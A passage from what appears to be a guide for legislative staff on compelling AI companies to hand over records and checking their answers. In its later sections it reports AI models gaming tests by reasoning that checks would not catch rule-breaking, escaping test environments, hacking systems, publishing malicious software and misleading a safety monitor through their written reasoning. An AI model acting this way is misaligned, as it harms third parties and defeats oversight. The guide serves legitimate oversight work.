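| New York | A committee's chair, vice-chair or majority | It can appoint someone to question a witness in another state | A court order, jail until the session ends, or a misdemeanour charge | Long Island estate agents, 2020 |
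| UK House of Commons | A select committee | None until the person enters the UK | Contempt, which in practice means a formal rebuke | Facebook documents, 2018 |
| Canadian House of Commons | A committee | None until the person or papers are in Canada | Contempt, with a rebuke or, in theory, jail | A government contractor, 2024 |
| European Parliament | Nobody, for private witnesses; committees can only invite them | None | Loss of lobbyists' passes | Amazon, 2024 |

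### California

A California committee chair needs several approvals before issuing a subpoena. Under the California State Assembly's *Legislative Oversight Handbook* (2017), the Speaker must approve the subject of an oversight hearing, and the committee must first ask for the testimony or documents in writing. If the company refuses, the chair applies to the Rules Committee at least 14 days before the hearing. The subpoena should show why the documents matter to the investigation.

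The penalties are severe on paper. The Legislature's sergeant-at-arms can arrest a witness who ignores a subpoena with only a signed and countersigned copy of a resolution, according to Public.Law's *Government Code section 9409*. Refusing to produce relevant documents is also a misdemeanour. Local prosecutors can bring that charge, so a California committee does not need President Trump's Justice Department, which Congress depends on to prosecute criminal contempt. When the Legislature is not in session, a committee can ask a state court to enforce the subpoena.

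Companies have better legal objections in California than in Congress. According to the handbook, witnesses can claim attorney-client privilege and trade secret protection, although the committee chair can rule on those claims. The state's trade secret privilege does not apply if it would conceal fraud or cause injustice. A committee that suspects a company of misleading the public about a dangerous model could rely on that exception.

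A California legislative committee can compel an executive to answer questions despite a claim of the right against self-incrimination. But the witness then gets immunity from prosecution over the matters covered, under the chapter reproduced in Justia's *2009 California Government Code* (2009). A committee should therefore talk to prosecutors before insisting on an answer, or it could accidentally protect the person most responsible for an incident.

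A subpoena also may not be able to force someone who lives outside California to appear, according to the handbook. This matters less for AI companies than for most, since many of their executives and engineers live in the state. A more serious limit is that a committee can investigate only topics on which the state can legislate, so Pentagon contracts are a poor choice. If Congress overrides state laws on AI development, a company could argue that California no longer has a legislative reason to demand its test results. The committee would then have to tie its request to another state power, such as consumer protection.

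During California's electricity crisis in June 2001, a state Senate committee subpoenaed the files of Enron, a Texas energy trader, to find out whether companies had manipulated prices. Enron sued to cancel the subpoena. *Enron Corp. agrees to turn over documents to Senate investigators* (Coleman, 2001) reports that the judge refused, but decided that the company was entitled to a protective order for sensitive trading and financial information. The committee's chairman, Joe Dunn, proposed fines that would start at $1,000 a day, double daily for ten days and then rise to $1 million a day. The Government Code's chapter on legislative witnesses does not mention such fines, so Enron might have challenged them.

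On 13 September, Enron agreed to hand over the documents under a confidentiality agreement, and Dunn said the committee would withdraw its contempt report. But the 133,464 documents Enron produced were mostly public records, and Dunn said they included none of the internal papers he wanted, according to the Berkeley Daily Planet (2002). By February 2002 the committee believed that Enron had destroyed subpoenaed documents. It voted 5–0 to ask a district attorney to investigate, AccessWDUN's *California Senate committee votes to pursue criminal charges against Enron* (2002) reports, and also asked the full Senate to find the company in contempt. The Legislature had not punished anyone for contempt since 1929, when the Senate voted to jail witnesses in an investigation of cement prices.

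A committee investigating an AI company should keep its contempt report ready until staff have read what the company sent. A California committee would also have nearly two years to work, because the state's new legislative session opens on 7 December 2026, four weeks before the new Congress, and runs until the end of November 2028.

### New York

In New York, a committee's chair can issue a subpoena without asking the chamber's leaders, under the New York State Senate's *Section 62-A Subpoenas; oaths* (2014). If the witness doesn't comply, the committee can ask a court to enforce the subpoena, much as a party to a lawsuit would. Defying the subpoena is also a class A misdemeanour, according to FindLaw's *Criminal contempt of the legislature*, and carries up to 364 days in jail.

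The state Senate used this power after Newsday found evidence of racial discrimination by estate agents on Long Island. Of 68 people invited to a hearing, 67 declined. In 2020 Senator James Skoufis's investigations committee sent 31 subpoenas, a step that *Skoufis Committee Issues First Legislative Subpoenas in Decades* (Rockland Times, 2020) describes as rare. Nearly everyone then complied. According to McDermott's *Lawmakers criticize agents named in Newsday investigation; agents deny bias*, the Senate sent a lawyer to court on the day of the hearing when four people from one firm did not respond, and Skoufis expected them to testify the following week.

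Those witnesses worked in New York. If a witness is elsewhere, a committee can appoint a commissioner to question them there, according to Bloomberg Government's *States Turning Up Investigative Heat When Congress Falls Flat* (2025). This helps when a former OpenAI employee in California wants to talk, but an unwilling one could probably refuse unless a California court intervened. AI companies with offices in New York are easier to serve with a subpoena, though they may still dispute whether it covers files they keep in California.

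### The Facebook documents in London

Most select committees of the UK House of Commons can "send for persons, papers and records". They normally invite witnesses and issue an order only if someone refuses. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, repeatedly declined to appear before the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee in 2018. He was outside the UK, so the committee could only warn that it would summon him the next time he entered the country.

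The committee got Facebook's documents from another visitor, Ted Kramer, founder of the American software company Six4Three. Kramer had obtained internal Facebook emails through his lawsuit in California over the company's decision to restrict developers' access to user data. When he came to London on business in November 2018, the committee's chairman, Damian Collins, ordered him to hand them over. The Commons sent its serjeant at arms to Kramer's hotel with a final warning and a two-hour deadline, according to Press Gazette's *MP leading UK ‘fake news’ inquiry seizes internal Facebook documents* (2018). Kramer missed the deadline. Officials escorted him to Parliament and told him that he risked a fine or even prison, and he then gave them the documents.

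Parliamentary privilege protected the committee when it published the Facebook papers, which a California court had sealed, according to *Seized cache of Facebook docs raise competition and consent questions*. UK Parliament's *Disinformation and 'fake news'* lists a first set from 5 December 2018 and a second from 18 February 2019. Collins concluded that Facebook had "whitelisted" some companies, including Netflix and Lyft, to give them greater access to data about users' friends, according to Research Live's *Parliament releases Facebook documents*. Facebook objected that the documents told only part of the story. The objection had some merit, because Facebook's opponent in a lawsuit had gathered the documents for its own case.

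Privilege did not protect Kramer in California, where the judge ordered him to surrender his laptop for inspection. Anyone who might carry an AI company's sealed or confidential files to London should get legal advice before travelling.

### Can the Commons still punish anyone?

Kramer gave way to a threat that the Commons might have been unable to carry out. The Commons has not fined anyone since 1666 or jailed anyone since the nineteenth century, and a modern court could find that a trial by MPs was unfair. In *Memorandum from Paul Evans, former Clerk of the Journals, House of Commons*, Evans recalls having to explain to committees that their powers were "almost unlimited in scope and reach and at the same time largely unenforceable". Officials strongly discouraged committees from using them.

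In 2016 the House formally admonished two witnesses for misleading a committee, according to the Hansard Society's *Will they come when you do call for them*. Dominic Cummings, who had run the main campaign to leave the European Union, then refused to appear before Collins's committee. The House admonished him in April 2019, and that July he became the prime minister's chief adviser.

In 2021 the Commons Privileges Committee proposed making it a crime to defy a committee's summons, with a court deciding on any fine or prison sentence (WiredGov). Parliament does not appear to have passed such a law. Kennon, who once ran the Commons' committee staff, argues in *The DCMS Committee, Facebook and parliamentary powers and privilege* that the Kramer case showed the existing powers work, but warns that using them this way could weaken Parliament's case for keeping them. His warning is reasonable,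 because a witness who refused to comply and went unpunished would show others that they could do the same.

In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to a session on AI security. It planned to ask whether they would accept compulsory reporting of serious incidents (UK Parliament, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). If the companies decline, Google is the easiest of the four to compel, because its main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. A committee could order DeepMind's managers to appear and bring documents.

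### Canada's power to order papers

Canadian House of Commons committees have a similar power under Standing Order 108(1)(a). The House's procedural manual sets almost no limits on the papers a committee can order, except that they must exist and be in Canada. Only the full House can punish a refusal. In April 2024 it called Kristian Firth, a contractor who worked on the government's ArriveCAN border app, into the chamber. The Speaker rebuked him for not answering a committee's questions, and MPs then questioned him. No private citizen had faced this since 1913, when the House jailed a businessman who would not answer.

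Committees have used the power to order documents about AI, but from the government. In February 2026 the science and research committee ordered documents about Canada's AI strategy. Officials estimated that producing them would cost C$1.19 million to C$1.33 million. A government MP, Taleeb Noormohamed, moved to cancel the order, according to the House of Commons of Canada's *SRSR Committee Meeting*. He pointed out that the task force's reports and more than 11,000 public submissions were already available.

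### What Canada obtained after Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the shooter from ChatGPT months earlier over worrying conversations but had not told the police.

OpenAI officials then met Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, on 24 February at his request. The Wire Report's *Solomon summons OpenAI officials over Tumbler Ridge report* (2026) used the word "summons", but a minister has no parliamentary power to summon a company. OpenAI presented no "substantial new safety measures" at the meeting, according to CFJC Today's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026). It later sent Solomon a letter describing immediate steps it was taking (OpenAI).

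In April, Solomon announced that Canada's AI safety institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols", according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). This was more than most governments get by asking. But protocols describe how staff should handle a dangerous user, and an investigator would also need the messages in which staff discussed the shooter. In September, press reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter. Prime Minister Mark Carney then promised that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, according to Karadeglija's *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). A committee should ask Solomon whether OpenAI had already told him what the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT contained.

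British Columbia's privacy commissioner, an independent officer of the province's legislature, ordered OpenAI to produce documents. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The commissioner can cite a 2024 precedent, in which the same court upheld an order against Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, because the company had collected images of people in the province.

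As of early December, no Canadian parliamentary committee appears to have ordered OpenAI to produce its internal records. *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament’s agenda* (Legree, 2026) reports that MPs from several parties are interested in creating a permanent committee on AI. Such a committee could begin with the records of OpenAI's Canadian staff and whatever the safety institute received.

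### The European Parliament

The European Parliament can set up a committee of inquiry if a quarter of its members request one. The committee investigates whether EU bodies or national governments broke EU law or applied it badly. Those bodies and governments must generally supply documents, with exceptions for secrecy and national security, but private companies and their executives can decline to take part. Parliament has sought stronger powers for more than a decade but has not obtained the consent it needs from the Council, which represents national governments, and the Commission.

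An inquiry into AI would therefore have to examine whether the Commission was enforcing the AI Act properly. Parliament's inquiry into the Volkswagen emissions scandal was similar, and its main findings in 2017 were about failures by the Commission and national governments.

The European Parliament can also withdraw lobbyists' passes from a company that does not attend its hearings. It did this to Amazon in February 2024, after the company missed hearings on working conditions in its warehouses. The penalty works only on companies that want to lobby in Brussels, as the large AI developers do.

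The Commission is the better source, because its AI Office receives companies' full safety frameworks and model reports. Under the EU treaties, the Commission must answer questions from members of Parliament, and an agreement between the two institutions lets selected members read confidential papers. That access can be poor, as in January 2021, when the Commission gave members less than an hour in a closed room to read a redacted contract for Covid vaccines. Some members later sued under the EU's public access law, and in 2024 a court ruled that the Commission had not properly justified some of the redactions. Members who want to read a model report should first settle the terms of access with the Commission, including what will be redacted and how long they will have to read it.

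### Why territory often matters more than formal power

In September 2026, an Australian Senate inquiry called Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to testify after an OpenAI agent hacked a health database, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (Reuters, 2026). *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that both decided not to attend on the date set, though Anthropic asked for another date. The Senate can jail people for contempt, but it cannot send an officer to arrest someone in California.

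Canada's ethics committee had the same problem in 2019, when it summoned Zuckerberg and Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, and neither came. The committee left the summons open in case they entered the country. Executives can stay away, but a company cannot easily avoid having local staff, offices and suppliers. A parliament should start with whoever holds the records locally, including a subsidiary, a testing company, a former employee or a government department. The local office may know little about how the company tests its models, so the parliament should check its answers against records from elsewhere.

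A government can also sue a company in the company's home courts. British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in California, according to *OpenAI, Sam Altman sued over Tumbler Ridge school shooting* (The News International, 2026). If the court does not dismiss such a case, it can order OpenAI to produce internal documents. In November, OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss Tumbler Ridge lawsuits and keep chat records sealed, arguing that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). Sealing the chats would not by itself protect OpenAI's internal discussion of the account from disclosure.

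### Sharing what one legislature obtains

Once a legislature publishes a document, every other legislature can use it. On 27 November 2018, days after Kramer handed over the Facebook papers, Collins hosted a hearing with members of eight other parliaments. He questioned a Facebook executive about an email from the papers, in which an engineer warned in 2014 that Russian internet addresses were drawing billions of data points a day from Facebook. Facebook replied that its engineers had investigated at the time and found no evidence of Russian activity. The exchange gave the visiting members a lead their own parliaments had been unable to obtain, though the email alone would have misled them if Facebook's explanation was right.

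Published documents also make later requests easier to write, because a committee in Ottawa or Sacramento can ask for the reply to a particular email or for an attachment missing from the published copy.

A committee that promises a company confidentiality may be unable to share the company's documents. Before it agrees, it should reserve the right to give copies to named committees in other legislatures, on condition that they protect the same passages. If the company refuses, the committee can at least publish a list of the documents, with dates and authors, so that other legislatures know what to request.

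## Checking whether the answer is complete and accurate

When a company answers, committee staff have to work out what is missing. They can start by asking whose files the company searched, which search terms it used, and what dates the search covered.

### What an incomplete answer looks like

Companies sometimes respond to a committee's request for records with a description of events. In August, House Democrats asked OpenAI and Anthropic for logs and received explanations instead. A summary contains only what its author noticed and thought worth repeating, so staff should compare it with at least some of the logs before accepting it.

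A percentage can mislead if the company does not say what it is a percentage of. In September Anthropic analysed training episodes in which Mythos 5 recognized a rule and then argued its way around it. In 42.1 per cent of these, the model reasoned that the tests would not check whether it followed the rule. These episodes made up only about 2 or 3 per cent of training, so the model reasoned this way in roughly 1 per cent of all episodes. Someone who took 42.1 per cent as the share of all episodes could overstate the problem about fortyfold.

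An answer may also cover only released models, which would have left out two of the four models in Anthropic's incidents.

Staff can detect missing custodians (the people whose files a company searches) by comparing employees' files. An email from one employee to another should turn up in both people's files. If it turns up only in the sender's, the company may not have searched the recipient's files, or the recipient may have deleted it. Staff can also count each person's messages by week. If a security manager has hundreds of messages in April and none in late May, when OpenAI's agents first reached the internet, the company should explain the gap.

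Finally, a company can hide a gap in its answer by handing over many irrelevant pages, as Backpage and Enron did. Staff should sort the pages by the requested item they answer, set aside duplicates and anything already public, and count the pages left for each item.

| Record | What a complete answer includes | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Every dataset, including rejected and deleted ones; dates of acquisition, first use and deletion; sizes that add up to the company's published total | European and Californian summaries, court filings, licensors' contracts, and websites' own records of visits by crawlers |
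| Risk evaluations | Every planned test, including abandoned ones; model version, safeguards and threshold; as many logs as there were runs | Testing vendors' logs, assessors' reports, and incident reports to agencies |
| Release decisions | Drafts and dissents as well as the final memo; approval for internal use; contacts with officials | Board minutes, agencies' copies of the same messages, and early customers' emails |
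| Government contracts | Every modification, with no gaps in the numbering; task orders, usage policies and side letters | Spending databases, the agency's copy, and resellers' contracts |

According to The Next Web, the House Democrats ended their August questions to OpenAI by asking what the company still did not know about the incident. Every request should include that question. A dated list of unknowns gives staff specific items to follow up on and makes it harder for the company to claim later that it had explained everything.

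### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

In its July review, Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, which is about 2 incidents per 100,000 runs. But one of the incidents took place over four separate runs, so Anthropic counted six affected runs in all, or about 4 per 100,000.

Both rates include only the incidents that the review detected. If it caught half of all incidents, the true rates are twice as high. The victims could not have corrected the count, since the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the incidents.

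The number of runs was also wrong, because the first search had left out the transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic's later search of about 481 million transcripts found only four incidents that severe. That is less than 1 per 100 million, more than 2,000 times lower than the July rate. The rate is lower because the larger total includes much work in which nobody had told the model to attack anything, not because the models had become 2,000 times safer. The July rate is the better guide to the danger of cybersecurity tests with accidental internet access, but neither rate applies to ordinary use.

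The wider search found all four known incidents again, but this is only weak evidence that it would find unknown ones, because Anthropic knew about those four when it designed the search. For a stronger test, an outside expert could stage some incidents, mix their logs in with real logs and count how many the search flags.

Small changes to a search can greatly change what it finds. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5's written reasoning misled the Anthropic monitor, which flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. In another incident, the monitor detected the harm only because the model had described it in its reasoning. Staff should ask the company to run its searches both with and without the model's reasoning.

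### A rate from a test designed to tempt the model

Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs, in tests it could not complete without escaping. Mills reports this figure just before her sources' estimate that AI companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Multiplying the two could mislead, because the 1.5 per cent comes only from tests that required escape. With 500,000 runs, for example, the result would be 7,500 escape attempts.

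That total is wrong because most tests do have a permitted solution. Suppose, for example, that only 2,000 of the 500,000 runs had no permitted solution. The model would have tried to escape in about 30 of them. The 1.5 per cent rate gives no information about the other 498,000 runs, where the number of escape attempts could be close to zero or, if some of those tests were also flawed, quite large.

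The same model can behave very differently from one test to the next. Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape in an Anthropic test based on ordinary coding work, but it took severely harmful actions in roughly 30 per cent of runs when the company re-created the Mythos 5 incident. An overall rate of misbehaviour averages results from a mix of tests that the company chose, so staff need the number of runs and incidents for each test. Rates from a single test are still useful for comparing models. In the coding test, Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape in 70 per cent of runs and the newer Opus 5 in 15 per cent.

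### What a clean sample of 300 logs can rule out

Suppose staff read 300 logs, chosen at random, and find no incidents. If 1 per cent of all logs contained an incident, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about 5 per cent (0.99 to the power of 300). The result is therefore fairly good evidence that fewer than 1 per cent of logs contain an incident, but it cannot show that none do.

If a random sample of *n* items contains no incidents, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 logs, the limit is 1 per cent, which would be about 1,400 of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July review.

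Random samples are a poor way to find very rare events. A sample of 300 from those runs would have had about a 1.3 per cent chance of including any of the six events that Anthropic found. Staff would have to read about 55,000 logs to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. They should use random samples to estimate how common a problem is, and targeted searches to look for the worst cases.

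The rule also applies to reassuring results that companies publish. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and tested eight production models in it, none of which attacked. A ninth model, which the company had trained to cheat, attacked in 38 per cent of runs. The margin of error on that figure suggests that the model was run about 50 times. If each production model was run the same number of times, its true attack rate could still be about 6 per cent.

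These calculations work only if the sample is random. Staff should get a complete numbered list of logs and choose the numbers themselves, because examples the company picks as representative are not a random sample. They should also draw some logs from each evaluation, because incidents can cluster in one evaluation. Four of the six runs in Anthropic's review came from one badly designed exercise.

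### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Two people who search the same logs separately can estimate how many incidents neither of them found. In a hypothetical example, reviewer A finds 40 incidents and reviewer B finds 30, with 20 on both lists. B has found half of A's incidents, which suggests that B catches about half of all incidents and that the total is about 60, twice B's 30. Together the reviewers have found 50 different incidents (40 + 30 − 20), which leaves about 10 that neither found.

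The estimated total is A's count times B's count, divided by the number they share: 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

The method assumes that B is equally likely to find an incident whether or not A found it. In practice, both will probably catch the obvious incidents and miss the subtle ones, so their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. If each looks for a different kind of problem, the lists will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high.

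Two copies of Claude would be a bad pair of reviewers, because the same misleading reasoning could fool both. A better pair might be a security expert and a program that is given only the model's actions. Both need to use the same definition of an incident, set in advance. The method cannot account for logs the company never handed over.

### Comparing the answer with records held elsewhere

A company that answers several investigators can contradict itself. Morrison Foerster advises companies to keep "one fact record", because inconsistent statements in different places "become the story". Staff should compare the company's answers to the committee, agencies, investors and courts in date order. A difference does not prove dishonesty, since the company may have learned something new between answers, but the company should be able to say when and how it learned it.

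Assessors' reports can also reveal gaps, for example by mentioning a kind of log that the committee never received.

Customers and victims have evidence that the company does not control. When Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, a public code repository, the software stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security tools removed it. PyPI should therefore have its own record of the upload and download times, which a committee could compare with those in Anthropic's transcript.

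Government bodies can also test a model themselves, as the UK AI Security Institute did in the test that led to its August incident report. The testers had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic, so the company's search for accidental access could have missed the incident.

Court records are valuable because an opposing lawyer has usually challenged them. But each side chose its exhibits to win a case, so staff should look for the rest of an email chain before relying on one message.

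### Employees who want to speak

Employees may be the only people who know that a record exists, but in 2024 they had little protection. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns. Most whistleblower laws did not help them because those laws protect reports of illegal conduct, and most of the dangers they feared did not involve breaking the law.

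California's SB 53 fixed part of this. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who report a catastrophic risk, and from using a contract or policy to stop them from reporting one. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees are protected only when they report a violation of SB 53. An engineer who notices a danger outside their job may therefore have no protection. The same may be true of anyone whose employment contract is not under California law.

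The law also limits who can receive a report. Its text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), lists the state attorney general, "a federal authority", a manager, and a colleague with power to investigate. A congressional committee might count as a federal authority, but the state Legislature and journalists are not on the list. California's general whistleblower law protects testimony to a legislative inquiry, but mainly testimony about violations of law.

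SB 53 creates records that a committee can request. Large developers must let covered employees report concerns anonymously and must give those who do monthly updates on any investigation. Every quarter, companies must give officers and directors summaries of the reports and the company's responses, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Those summaries would show whether the board heard a warning. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes an exception for any officer or director whom the employee has accused. The committee should let the company remove details that could identify the employee.

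A U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would go further. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security that their company had failed to address, even if the company had broken no law. They could take the report to any member of Congress, including one in the minority party. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into private arbitration. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, after 180 days without a final decision, sue in federal court. The remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay.

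The bill also borrows its rules of proof from an aviation safety law. An employee has to show only that reporting a concern contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. These rules would help in cases like one that Sayidali and colleagues describe. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company alleges misconduct and says the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. She denies the misconduct, and outsiders cannot easily tell who is right.

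Companies can reasonably worry that disgruntled staff will use such a law to leak trade secrets. The bill limits that risk by protecting only lawful reports to officials, Congress and people inside the company, not leaks to the press.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and 22 groups have since endorsed it, according to his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But PolicySoup's bill tracker still lists it as in committee (*AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical language as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The protections do not appear to have become law by early December. If Congress does not enact them by 3 January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. On 30 November the House also postponed a separate whistleblower bill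 for employees of federal contractors, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026).

For now, anyone thinking of contacting a committee should see a lawyer first. Committee staff can also expose a source by accident. If only four people have seen a memo and a subpoena gives its exact title, the company can narrow its search to those four. Staff can instead ask for every memo on the subject.

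### Lies, omissions and destroyed records

Knowingly making a false statement about something important to a congressional committee's investigation is a federal crime, even if the statement is in a letter and not under oath. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, the same as for perjury, which is lying under oath. In 2018 Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, pleaded guilty to lying in a written statement to two congressional committees about a planned building in Moscow.

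Corruptly obstructing a committee's investigation also carries up to five years in prison. Destroying, altering or hiding a record to keep it out of a congressional proceeding carries up to twenty. As with contempt, the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute.

A misleading answer is often legal. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one in Zurich. That was true, but he had also had a personal account in Geneva. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out his perjury conviction, reasoning that the lawyer should have noticed the evasion and asked again. An AI executive asked about escapes by internal models could rely on the same rule by replying that no *released* model has escaped.

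Omissions are even harder to punish, because leaving something out is generally a crime only if the person had a legal duty to disclose it, such as under a subpoena. Staff should also require a signed statement that the company has searched everywhere it agreed to search and has produced everything it found, apart from listed exceptions. House committees normally accept a lawyer's signature, but the signature of the employee who ran the search is more useful, because that person knows what the search left out.

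A committee should make it easy for companies to correct honest mistakes, which are not crimes. Anthropic, for example, revised an early explanation in September. If companies risk prosecution whenever they make such a revision, their lawyers will tell them to explain as little as possible.

### Who can read the logs

A committee lawyer can read an email without help, but a model's log is much harder to read. In each run in Anthropic's four incidents, the model did between 10 and 34 hours of work, and an important action may be a single line of code. The model's written reasoning can also mislead a reader, as it misled Anthropic in July. Mythos 5 took the 2026 date as proof that its surroundings were staged.

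An expert would know to ask for experiments as well as the log. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer evidence that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mostly continued until the evidence was unambiguous. A committee cannot repeat that experiment without access to the exact model, so it needs an expert to specify the experiment and check that the company ran it fairly.

Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment until it stopped funding the office in 1995. GAO now has a science and technology team that can help a committee. For a long investigation, a committee should hire at least one person who has run AI evaluations and another who has investigated computer break-ins.

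Outside experts can fill the gaps, but many of them have worked for AI companies, own shares in them or depend on them for access. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave few people who understand the logs. A committee can instead publish the experts' ties, choose two experts whose ties differ, and have both sign a confidentiality agreement with the committee rather than the company. California may eventually make experts easier to find. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state adopted laws in September to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors.

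The experts will need AI to search millions of logs. They should not rely only on the model they are investigating, or on a search tool that its developer controls. An open model running on the committee's own computers may be less capable, but staff can test it on known incidents, and the company cannot see what they search for.
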